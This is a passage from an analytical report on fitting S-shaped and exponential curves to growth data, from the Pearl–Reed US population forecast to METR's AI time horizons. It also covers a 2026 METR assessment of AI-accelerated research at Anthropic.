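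The exponent depends on what else is in the model. Adding a parameter for how suddenly growth slows near the ceiling raised the best exponent for Ebola from 0.85 to 0.96 and the estimated final size from 11,000 cases to 13,000. Tests on data simulated from the fitted curves recovered the parameters accurately, even with 20% noise. But the simulated data covered the outbreaks' later stages as well as their growth, so the tests give little evidence that early forecasts are reliable.

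Karami and colleagues simulated only growth, generating cases from the model without a ceiling, with an exponent of 0.98. After 50 observations, the upper end of the typical 95% interval for the exponent was only about 2% to 7% above the lower end, depending on the noise. For r, the gap was 17% to 38%. So analysts can measure the exponent fairly precisely if they know there is no ceiling. The simulation did not test whether they could distinguish growth with a low exponent from growth nearing a ceiling, which is the problem forecasters face.

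### The ceiling on the American population

The logistic curve became famous through a population forecast. *Using Original Sources to Teach the Logistic Equation* (Shulman, 1997) reprints long passages from the original papers. The Belgian mathematician Pierre-François Verhulst proposed the equation in 1838 and later named the curve. He used the United States as an example of unchecked growth, since its population had been multiplying by about 2.1 every 25 years.

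In 1920, Raymond Pearl and Lowell Reed of Johns Hopkins University independently arrived at Verhulst's equation and fitted it to the 13 American censuses from 1790 to 1910. They reasoned that a population in a limited area grows in proportion both to its present size and to the "still unutilized potentialities of population support". They wrote that a curve fitted to past data cannot by itself demonstrate the law behind the growth, and that their forecast would hold only if no "cataclysmic alteration of circumstances" intervened.

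Their curve had a ceiling of 197.27 million people. *The Logistic Curve and the Census Count of 1940* (Pearl, Reed and Kish, 1940) checked it against three new censuses, then fitted a second curve to all the data up to 1940. The table compares both curves with the census counts in Texas A&M University's *U.S. Population Data*.

| Year | Census (millions) | Curve fitted to 1790–1910 | Curve fitted to 1790–1940 |
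|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 105.7 | 107.4 | 106.1 |
| 1930 | 122.8 | 122.4 | 120.1 |
| 1940 | 131.7 | 136.3 | 132.8 |
| 1950 | 151.3 | 148.7 | 143.8 |
| 1960 | 179.3 | 159.2 | 153.0 |
| 1970 | 203.2 | 167.9 | 160.4 |
| 2000 | 281.4 | 184.7 | 174.3 |
| Ceiling | | 197.3 | 184.0 |

The first curve was very accurate for three decades. It missed the 1930 census by a quarter of one percent and was less than 4% too high in 1940. An exponential based on the average growth from 1790 to 1910, 30% per decade, would have done far worse, giving 202 million in 1940 and 979 million in 2000. Pearl and Reed were right that growth was slowing, but the population passed the curve's ceiling in the 1960s.

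The original ceiling of 197 million was 2.1 times the 1910 population, which put the inflection point at about 1914, just after the last census in the data. Early estimates tend to place the inflection point close to the present, as this one did, and a forecaster in 1920 would have done better to treat 197 million as a lower bound.

The second curve shows that updating a forecast with new data can make it worse. Slow growth in the 1930s lowered the curve's ceiling by 7%, shortly before growth picked up again. The new curve fitted the 16 censuses better than the old one, with a typical error of 0.88 million instead of 1.37 million, but its forecast was worse for every later census in the table. Pearl and colleagues had declined to say which curve would do better in 1950.

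A logistic curve that Texas A&M University fitted to the US censuses up to 2000 levels off at 442.5 million people. It gives a population of 7.8 million in 1790, about twice the real number, so a single logistic curve no longer describes the whole record well.

According to *Verhulst-type equation and the universal pattern for global population growth* (2025), Pearl and Reed suggested that a population may pass through a series of logistic curves with different ceilings, each beginning well before the last has flattened, so that no plateau ever appears. This would let them keep the theory even if a population outgrew a predicted ceiling. The paper attributes the country's later growth to its being an open system, unlike the population of the whole world. A series of curves may well describe history better, but it makes the current ceiling much less useful for forecasting, because the next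 curve may begin before the population reaches it.

Forecasts of world population fared no better. Pearl and others predicted a series of ceilings, and the population passed every one (*Ecology of the Anthropocene signals hope for consciously managing the planetary ecosystem*, 2021). More than thirty years after Pearl, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues found that a hyperbolic curve, which has no ceiling, fitted two thousand years of population estimates. Taken literally, the curve predicted an infinite population on 13 November 2026, the date in the title of their 1960 paper.

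#### Feller's objection

In 1940, the mathematician William Feller published a general criticism of the logistic curve, *On the logistic law of growth and its empirical verifications in biology*. According to Winley's *An Investigation of the Logistic Model of Population Growth* (2011), Feller took S-shaped data from an experiment, picked several other S-shaped functions at random and ranked them all by the usual measures of fit, and the logistic came last. Feller concluded that the many published cases in which the logistic curve matched real growth added no significant evidence for it beyond the plausibility of its derivation.

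One data set cannot show that the logistic is generally worse than its rivals, but Feller's argument does not require it to be worse. If many S-shaped functions fit the same growth data, a good fit supports all of them, and they can have different ceilings. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Pearl Verhulst logistic process* likewise says that close fits, including the one to the American population, led people to wrongly treat the curve as a universal law.

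A population can also shrink instead of continuing to grow or levelling off. In *Declining harbour seal abundance in a previously recovering meta-population* (2025), ecologists fitted an exponential and a logistic curve to counts of seals in the waters between Denmark and Sweden, where growth seemed to have slowed after decades of recovery. The number of seals then fell. An exponential curve with a positive growth rate cannot fall, and neither can a logistic curve that starts below its ceiling.

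### Forecasts that kept expecting a levelling-off

*The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten essay on AI forecasting, collects cases in which experts repeatedly predicted a slowdown that did not come. (A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve.) In one case, forecasters for the World Energy Outlook, the International Energy Agency's yearly report, expected year after year that the amount of new solar capacity would level off or even drop a little, but it kept growing at about the same rate.

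The United Nations made a similar mistake about fertility. In countries where birth rates were falling, its demographers assumed in each new projection that the decline would soon slow, but the rates kept falling as fast as before. The demographers were right that a birth rate cannot fall forever. South Korea's may have stopped falling in 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten, while those of Colombia and Chile were still falling.

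In both cases the forecasters repeated the mistake after their earlier forecasts had failed, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But both cases come from an essay written to collect mistaken predictions of a slowdown, including an early sigmoid fit to AI data. They are evidence that such a bias can persist for years in expert institutions, but they can't be used to estimate how often forecasters who expect a levelling-off are wrong, because nobody collected the successful forecasts.

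The essay also discusses the air speed record, which did stop rising. Before that, it rose through three or four generations of technology, including propellers and turbojets, in a pattern of stacked logistic curves. Engineers improved each technology until it approached its limits, then replaced it with a better one. An analyst who correctly worked out the limit of propellers and took it as the limit of the record would have forecast too low a peak.

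The series ended at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. The essay attributes this partly to the limits of the last technology and partly to a lack of economic and regulatory will to develop the next. So the speed record alone was not enough for a correct forecast, which would also have required an engineer's estimate of how fast the existing technology could go and an economist's judgement about whether anyone would pay for a successor.

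### How far the epidemic analogy holds

The mathematics of the logistic curve is the same whatever the curve measures, so that part of the analogy carries over to AI. But epidemiologists have much better information to add to the curve than AI forecasters do.

Epidemic forecasters can count the population, which limits the size of an outbreak even when the susceptible share is uncertain. The number of potential users, both people and firms, similarly limits the spread of AI products. For AI capability, no one knows of a stock of possible improvements that each advance uses up, let alone how large it is.

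Epidemiologists also know why growth slows. Each infection leaves one fewer susceptible person, so the next is harder to cause. They can estimate some rates separately, for example by observing how long patients take to recover, and they can learn from earlier outbreaks. AI forecasters have no earlier boom of the same kind to learn from. As Astral Codex Ten points out, it is unclear why scaling laws, the regular improvements that come with larger models and more data, work or whether they might stop. Researchers have found ways round shortages of training data, but no one can say how long they will keep doing so.

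AI forecasters can measure some of the inputs to AI progress. They know how data centres work and what they cost to build, and the essay reports that forecasters who study these inputs expect developers can keep scaling at the current rate for a few more years. With this kind of evidence, forecasters can spot an approaching constraint before it appears in any capability curve.

However, capability can keep growing after one of its inputs reaches a limit. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that growth in investment multiplies effective compute by 2.5 a year. Investment cannot grow at that rate for long, since ten more years would multiply it by almost 10,000. If it stopped growing while hardware and algorithms kept improving at their present rates, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year instead of about elevenfold. If capability is proportional to effective compute, its curve would bend and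 then continue as a slower exponential, like the Spanish epidemic under a lockdown that was too weak. But algorithmic progress might slow as well, because researchers need computing power for experiments.

Human decisions complicate forecasts of both epidemics and AI. Spain tightened its lockdown in the middle of the epidemic, and companies or governments could alter the course of AI by investing more or less, or by restricting development. A forecast that assumes present policies can be well reasoned and still turn out wrong because the policies changed.

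The epidemic analogy is weakest for accelerating growth. In a simple epidemic, the supply of susceptible people only shrinks, so the proportional growth rate can only fall. AI systems that help to develop their successors could make AI's growth rate rise, and an analyst who uses only epidemic models rules this out in advance. In a 1925 address that Shulman reprints in part, the statistician Udny Yule pointed out that the percentage growth rate of a logistic curve falls continuously from the start. A population whose percentage growth rate is steadily rising therefore cannot be following a single logistic curve. It might be moving from a slow cycle of growth to a faster one, as when an agricultural country industrialises, or it might be a mixture of two populations on separate cycles. METR's doubling times have shortened in recent years. If this reflects a change in AI rather than in the tasks,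 a single logistic curve cannot describe the whole record, although a new and faster one may have begun.

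## Which curve fits measured AI capabilities best?

Since 2025, analysts have fitted more than a dozen curves to measurements of AI capability, most of them to METR's time horizons. Several analysts used nearly the same data but reached opposite conclusions because they compared different curves and scored the fit differently.

### METR's exponential trend

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, METR's original paper on time horizons, reported that the time horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon h against the release date d,

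log h = b0 + b1 × d,

which makes h exponential in d. On models released between early 2019 and March 2025, METR found that an exponential fitted much better than a linear or a hyperbolic curve. METR doesn't use a logistic curve because it has seen no sign of growth slowing, and because early data determine the ceiling so poorly.

Later estimates of the doubling time were shorter. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, August 2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR's revised estimates are 196 days since 2019 and 131 days since 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) lists their 95% intervals as 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, which do not overlap. The estimate since 2019 includes the models since 2023, so the doubling times before and after 2023 must differ by more than these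 two figures do. A single exponential since 2019 is therefore doubtful. The choice of period matters to a forecast because, over two years, a doubling time of 196 days multiplies the horizon by 13, and one of 131 days multiplies it by 48.

### A sigmoid fitted to the same data

In February 2026, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argued that METR's data support a plateau about as well as continued exponential growth. They took the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 in February 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025, and fitted a logistic curve,

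h = γσ(δ1 × d + δ2),

in which γ is the ceiling. METR had reported that a fit of this kind puts the inflection point far in the future. Ge and colleagues got 6 June 2025. Only three of their 15 models came out after that date.

According to Ge and colleagues, METR's exponential accounts for 98% of the variance in the logarithms of the horizons, and METR took this as strong evidence for an exponential trend. But such high figures are easy to get, as the earlier example of seven invented systems on a logistic curve showed.

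Ge and colleagues also proposed a reason to expect a plateau. Since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, developers have trained "reasoning" models to work through a problem in writing before they answer. The researchers treat this as a separate technology that multiplies what the base model can do:

h = γ1 × b(d) × (1 + γ2 × r(d)).

Here b is the ability of the base model and r is the quality of its reasoning, which is zero for models without reasoning training. With each modelled as a sigmoid, the fit put the inflection point of base ability at 21 November 2024 and that of reasoning at 6 June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then levels off.

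They proved a more general result about technologies that mature one after another. Let k technologies have inflection points a distance α apart, with α at least 2, and let capability be their product:

f(x) = σ(x − α) × σ(x − 2α) × … × σ(x − kα).

Before the first inflection point, f grows roughly like e^(kx), and after the last it levels off. In between, it is close to exp(−(α/2)(k − x/α)²), whose proportional growth rate is k − x/α. This rate falls steadily because each technology stops contributing as it matures, so a pure product of sigmoids cannot reproduce shortening doubling times. The two-component model can, because its factor 1 + γ2 × r(d) is close to 1 at first and grows rapidly later.

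The plateau follows from the assumption that k is fixed. Ge and colleagues acknowledge this and leave it to experts to judge whether another breakthrough as large as reasoning is likely. They also concede that they tested every curve on the data used to fit it, that their models have more parameters than METR's, and that nobody has validated the assumption that the components multiply. They consider continued exponential growth plausible and offer the plateau as an alternative that deserves equal attention.

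### Minutes or logarithms

Most of the disagreement about the inflection point comes from how the two groups measured error. METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon, while Ge and colleagues, for their single sigmoid, minimised squared errors in the horizon itself. In an invented example of how much this matters, the horizons of eight AI systems follow an exact exponential, except that the last is 96 minutes instead of 128.

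| System | Measured horizon (minutes) | Exponential | Logistic, ceiling 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 4.6 |
| 5 | 16 | 16 | 12.8 |
| 6 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| 7 | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| 8 | 96 | 128 | 96 |
| Sum of squared errors, in minutes | | 1,024 | 31 |
| Sum of squared errors, in doublings | | 0.17 | 12.6 |

When error is measured in minutes, the logistic curve fits far better than the exponential. Even the exponential that minimises squared minutes has an error of about 84. The logistic curve's inflection point is at the seventh system, so an analyst would conclude that growth had already begun to level off, even though the only departure from exponential growth is one measurement that is 25% low, far less than METR's typical error. When error is measured in doublings, the same logistic curve fits very badly, because it puts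 the first system's horizon at less than a fifth of the measured value.

Fitting a curve by minimising squared errors in minutes gives the small early horizons almost no weight. A curve that predicted zero for the first four systems would add only 85 to the total squared error, while a 10% error on a horizon of 128 minutes adds 164. The shape of the fitted curve therefore depends on the last few models. This method makes sense if every horizon is uncertain by the same number of minutes, but METR's errors are closer to a constant factor, so fitting the logarithms of the horizons suits these data better.

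A drawback of using logarithms is that they give GPT-2 as much weight as GPT-5, so a real slowdown among the newest models would barely move the fitted line. Analysts who use them need to check separately whether recent models fall below the line.

The scores for the two-component models are also hard to interpret. Ge and colleagues report average errors of 27 for the single sigmoid, 204 for the two-component model with sigmoids, 340 for METR's exponential and 2,875 for the two-component model with exponentials. Judging by their size, these are in squared minutes. The two-component model with exponentials becomes METR's exponential as γ2 approaches zero, so with the right parameters it could have scored about 340. It scored far worse because Ge and colleagues fitted it to AI models' passes and failures on individual tasks, then measured its error in squared minutes. They call comparisons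 across different fitting methods unfair.

### What later models did to the forecasts

The published figures imply that the single sigmoid's ceiling is below about 5 hours 15 minutes. The curve's average squared error over 15 models is 27, so it misses no model by more than about 20 minutes. GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, which means the curve was at most about 2 hours 37 minutes when GPT-5 came out. That was two months after the inflection point, when the curve was already above half its ceiling.

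On 20 February 2026, eleven days after the date on the preprint, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval is very wide, but even its lower end is slightly above the highest ceiling the sigmoid could have had. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that by November models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours.

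The two-component model did better but was probably also too low. Extending GPT-5's horizon at one doubling every seven months gives about 6 hours in June 2026, when the model still matched METR's trend. Both sigmoids had reached their inflection points by then, and a sigmoid can at most double after that point, so the model's final level could be no more than about four times 6 hours, or 25 hours.

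The seven-month exponential was also too low. Starting from GPT-5, it gives a horizon of only about 11 hours in November 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. A working week is already at that 80th percentile. METR measured the later horizons partly on new tasks, so exact comparisons are unreliable, but the sigmoid missed by too much for the change of tasks to be a likely explanation.

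These results refute one low ceiling, but logistic curves with higher ceilings remain possible. Sandberg and colleagues recommend reading early estimates as lower bounds, and a ceiling of about five hours would have been correct if read that way.

### Four shapes that fit equally well

The online reanalysis *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* avoids the choice between minutes and logarithms by working from the results on individual tasks. Like the ECI, it gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. Difficulty rises with the logarithm of human time, but tasks of the same length can differ. The analysis then lets ability follow one of four curves over time:

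- linear, which corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon
- quadratic, which is superexponential
- a power law, which can be slower or faster than exponential
- a saturating S-curve

The reanalysis compared four statistical models by leave-one-out prediction, which estimates how well a model predicts each result from all the others and adds up the logarithms of the probabilities it gave those results. On METR's revised data, the totals differed by at most about 6 points. The reanalysis treats the four models as equally good at that margin, although their forecasts differed much more.

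| Shape of ability | One-month horizon: mean date (95% interval) | 125-year horizon: mean date (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | September 2028 (March 2028 to May 2029) | July 2032 (June 2031 to October 2033) |
| Power law | January 2028 (May 2027 to January 2029) | June 2030 (December 2028 to January 2033) |
| Quadratic | November 2027 (March 2027 to October 2028) | December 2029 (July 2028 to March 2032) |
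| Saturating | almost never | almost never |

The month here appears to mean about 730 clock hours rather than the 167 hours of a working month, because the linear curve doubles every 4.3 months and would pass 167 hours well before September 2028. The linear and quadratic curves reach the one-month threshold ten months apart and the 125-year threshold more than two and a half years apart. If the linear curve reaches one month in September 2028, it gives a horizon of about 21 hours in November 2026. The reported horizon of one working week is almost one doubling higher, but that difference is within the usual error of a single measurement, so it doesn't show which curve fits better.

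Leave-one-out prediction is a weak test of a growth curve. The model predicts a missing result using later AIs' results and the same AI's results on other tasks, so a curve can score well even if it can't forecast anything. The power law's fitted exponent did give some evidence against slower-than-exponential growth. In the fit of a curve that goes to infinity on a definite date, the data hardly changed the prior for that date.

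In the comments, a METR researcher noted that the horizon data go back to 2019 and guessed that a linear or slightly accelerating curve would fit the whole period best. The author refitted all four shapes to the longer record. Their scores now differed by at most about 3 points, but the older AI models added a kink that no single smooth curve fit well.

The reanalysis also disputed METR's horizons at 80% success, arguing that they were about ten times too long because the hardest tasks of a given length pull down the average success rate. METR's researcher replied that METR fits its curve to all tasks of each length, so the curve already includes much of this variation. The reanalysis's author withdrew the claim that METR's method describes only typical tasks. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model, got 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's, and suspected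 that the reanalysis had treated errors in estimated task lengths as real differences in difficulty. The disagreement shifts the curve up or down without changing its shape, but it does affect the forecast dates. With the linear curve, the one-month threshold falls in February 2029 under one definition of 80% success and October 2030 under the other.

### Testing curves on data they have not seen

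In April 2026, Epoch AI set up a contest closer to real forecasting. It used four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from mathematics benchmarks, and another from WeirdML, a test in which models write machine-learning code. To each it fitted eight curves:

1. a single straight line
2. separate straight lines for reasoning and other models
3. a straight line with at most one bend
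4. a straight line plus a term that accelerates slowly, with the logarithm of time
5. a quadratic
6. a power law with an exponent above 1
7. an exponential
8. a hyperbola

Because the horizon enters as a logarithm, the straight line stands for exponential growth in hours and the exponential for something much faster.

Epoch AI scored the curves by expanding-window cross-validation. It fitted each curve to the earliest models, measured the curve's errors on later ones, then added one more model to the fitting data and repeated. For the time horizon, the first window ended in January 2024. Epoch AI had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly by their errors over the six months after each window. It also checked whether dropping single observations, or a tenth of the data, would change which curve scored best.

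A single straight line fit the data since 2023 poorly on the ECI, the time horizon and the mathematics index. A pair of lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, fit best across all three. Reasoning models had a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Several accelerating curves fit nearly as well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth law.

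A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. Models get only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that developers' reinforcement learning has not focused on such conditions. But the data include only about a year of models from before the reasoning era, so a speed-up could also have gone undetected. The other three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers and reinforcement learning works well, so the acceleration they show may not extend to other kinds of work.

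None of the eight curves has a ceiling, so the comparison doesn't test continued growth against a logistic curve that has yet to bend. It is evidence against a slowdown up to early 2026, because the pair of lines and the bent line could have shown one and neither did. An analyst could not have used the winning pair of lines to forecast the acceleration before September 2024, because fitting a line to reasoning models requires data on them.

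Epoch AI and Ge et al. both attribute recent growth to the arrival of reasoning models. Their forecasts diverge because Epoch AI's line for these models continues upwards, while Ge et al. give reasoning a ceiling. We can't tell which forecast is right from how well each predicts data from before the ceiling would take effect.

### How the scale creates the shape

All these comparisons take the vertical axis as given. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no known measure of AI capability has equal intervals, whereas each degree Celsius is the same increase in temperature. Without such a scale, steady progress can look like a sudden jump or a stall.

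Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this problem on METR's results for 26 AI models and 228 tasks. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time t that people need. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible rising curve f, known as a spline:

log(p/(1 − p)) = α − β × f(log t),

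where p is the probability of success, α the model's ability and β a slope shared by all models. In a fuller version, tasks of the same length can also differ in difficulty. They divided METR's 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted the results in each group from the other four. Both versions had better average scores than the straight line on all 12 of their measures of accuracy.

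The curve is close to a straight line over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for an AI than tasks that take them a few minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. For models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, some of the new estimates fall outside METR's 95% intervals.

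The consequences for the shape follow from the equation. At the 50% horizon h, the left side is zero, so f(log h) = α/β. Differentiating with respect to time gives

growth rate of h = (rate of increase of α/β) / (slope of f at log h).

Suppose ability rises steadily and f, which gives ability as a function of the logarithm of the time horizon, is a straight line. The horizon then grows exponentially. If f is curved, the horizon's doubling time is proportional to the slope of f, so it halves where f is half as steep. A chart of time horizons could therefore show a dramatic acceleration or the start of a plateau even if ability keeps rising at the same pace.

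Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute METR's exponential trend. Their estimates of ability, once rescaled, nearly matched METR's published horizons, and did so more closely than their own new horizons. METR's chart may therefore describe steadily rising ability quite well even where its values in hours are wrong. But the longest tasks take about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line beyond them.

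### When the tasks run out

The curve is also least reliable at the end that matters most for its shape. Few of the tasks are long enough to challenge the newest models, so assumptions have more influence on those models' horizons. A METR note from 2026 gives several examples:

- METR corrected a statistical mistake in March 2026, and recent models' horizons fell by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on earlier ones.
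- Reasonable alternatives to METR's success curve lower recent horizons by up to 35%.
- Removing the roughly 15% of tasks that are public cuts the horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over 7, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which it did unusually well.
- Correcting for errors in the lengths of tasks might lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

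Lowering only the newest time horizons changes the shape of the curve. A 35% reduction is about 0.6 doublings, which is more than a logistic curve has fallen below its early exponential trend when it reaches a quarter of its ceiling. Overestimating the newest horizons could therefore hide the beginning of a plateau or make exponential growth look superexponential. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

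The average doubling time is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in human completion times through the calculation. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people moved them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, because most of these errors affect old and new models alike. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR gave harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, those tasks would look too short, which might affect old and new models differently and make the doubling time wrong.

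### METR's update of November 2026

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues extended the measurements to much longer tasks and found that the exponential trend had continued. The horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, according to Faisal. Part of the update covered tasks where success is hard to check. In one, according to Newsroom America, AI models designed new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

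METR does see progress on hard-to-verify tasks. It rates the test designs of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 as "borderline above the bar", while those of models from a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two grades show improvement, but not whether it is speeding up or slowing down, because nobody knows how far apart the grades are. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

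OpenAI likewise found that its models do worse on real work assigned by its employees than on METR's original tasks. Naam (2026) estimated the gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, time horizons inferred from ECI scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for its own internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. A constant gap would lower the capability curve without changing its shape, but Naam argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This evidence covers only four months at one company, and Naam's comparison uses horizons extrapolated from ECI scores rather than measured by METR. If the result holds up, a single growth law would not describe both benchmark tasks and real research.

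### What the fits exclude and what they leave open

For software tasks that a computer can check, the measured horizons are hard to reconcile with a ceiling of a few hours, growth by a constant number of hours a year, or one fixed doubling time since 2019. The evidence against a slowdown since 2024 is also fairly strong, because Epoch AI tested its curves on later data and the horizon kept growing after that test. Growth could now be exponential at a new, faster rate, or the growth rate could still be rising.

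A logistic curve also fits the data if its ceiling is high enough. If the current time horizon is 40 hours and doubles every 3.6 months, a ceiling of 80 hours would put AI at the inflection point, where growth has slowed to half its initial rate. The early doubling time would then have been 1.8 months. METR's shortest estimate of the doubling time in January 2026 was 89 days, or 2.9 months, which makes such a low ceiling unlikely. If the doubling time really rose from 2.9 to 3.6 months, the ceiling would be about 210 hours, but METR changed its tasks between the two estimates, so the difference could easily be an artefact.

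If the time horizon had a ceiling of 400 hours, growth would have slowed by only 10% so far, lengthening the doubling time from about 3.2 months to 3.6. That change is too small to detect in any of the data sets above. The horizon would still pass a working month (167 hours) but never reach a working year (2,000 hours).

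## Has progress sped up in 2026, and can the cause be identified?

Test scores can show that progress has sped up, but forecasters also need to know why. Progress may keep accelerating if AI systems are speeding up the research that produces their successors, but it won't if companies have only had a one-time gain. In November and December 2026, METR published an assessment of research inside Anthropic, and both OpenAI and Anthropic released training data that AI companies usually keep secret.

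### The feedback loop

Better AI supplies more research labour, which produces more research results, and those results make AI better. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calls algorithmic improvements that raise effective compute "compute multipliers". Finding more of them takes both labour and computing power for experiments. Researchers pick the easy ones first, so each new multiplier takes more work than the last.

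A simple equation can express this. Let A be the product of all compute multipliers so far, L research labour and X the computing power for experiments. The growth rate of A is

g = k × L^a × X^(1−a) × A^(−b),

where a is the weight of labour relative to compute and b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose that AI multiplies the work of a human staff H, and does so more as A rises:

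L = H × A^s.

With staff and computing power held fixed, g is proportional to A^(as − b). The outcome depends on the strength of the loop,

φ = a × s/b.

If φ is above 1, each improvement raises the growth rate, and A follows the hyperbolic equation from the start of this report, with p = as − b. If φ is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If φ is below 1, A keeps growing, but more and more slowly.

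For example, suppose labour and compute matter equally (a = 1/2) and each doubling of A makes ideas 1.5 times harder to find. If AI quadruples research labour while A doubles, research effort doubles and the growth rate rises by a third. If AI only doubles labour, effort rises by 41% and the growth rate falls by 6%.

Real companies also keep hiring people and buying computers. Let c be the combined growth rate of these two inputs, weighted by a and 1 − a. Then

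dg/dt = g × (c − b(1 − φ)g).

For φ below 1, this is the logistic equation again, but with the growth rate following the S-curve. The rate levels off at 1/(1 − φ) times what it would be without AI's help, so a loop with a strength of 0.5 eventually doubles the pace of algorithmic progress. For φ above 1, the pace has no upper limit.

In the table, the pace starts at 1 when AI begins to help, and c is 1 a year, so the inputs grow 2.7-fold a year.

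| Loop strength φ | Months until the pace doubles | Pace one year after that |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 22 | 2.3 |
| 0.75 | 13 | 2.9 |
| 1 | 8 | 5.4 |
| 1.25 | 6 | 39 |

These numbers are invented, and a real loop would strengthen gradually instead of switching on at once. Even so, a doubled pace is compatible with a loop above or below the threshold. Telling the two apart early is the same problem as finding the ceiling of a logistic curve, except that the data are estimates of a growth rate, which are noisier than estimates of a level.

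### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

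METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

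That interval does not account for the choice of method. METR's other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gives two possible explanations for this lower estimate. One is that Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, which would make the speed-up at Anthropic look larger than it was. The other is that rival companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so their scores would be a poor guide to what happened at Anthropic.

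The shape of the speed-up is also uncertain. Anthropic's Mythos models did much better than their predecessors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that data from the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in slope. The unreleased models in METR's data rule out that explanation. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted the data and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. If so, the part of the gain that came from the jump would not recur every year.

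*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the speed-up. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, while other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. It found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, including, according to Cotra, the reasons for attributing the speed-up to AI. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The 80% is therefore the judgement of a small group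 of well-informed people. That judgement deserves some weight because the result went against their expectations. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

METR's companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

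### How much research labour a doubling requires

Cotra reasons that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have multiplied research labour by much more than two.

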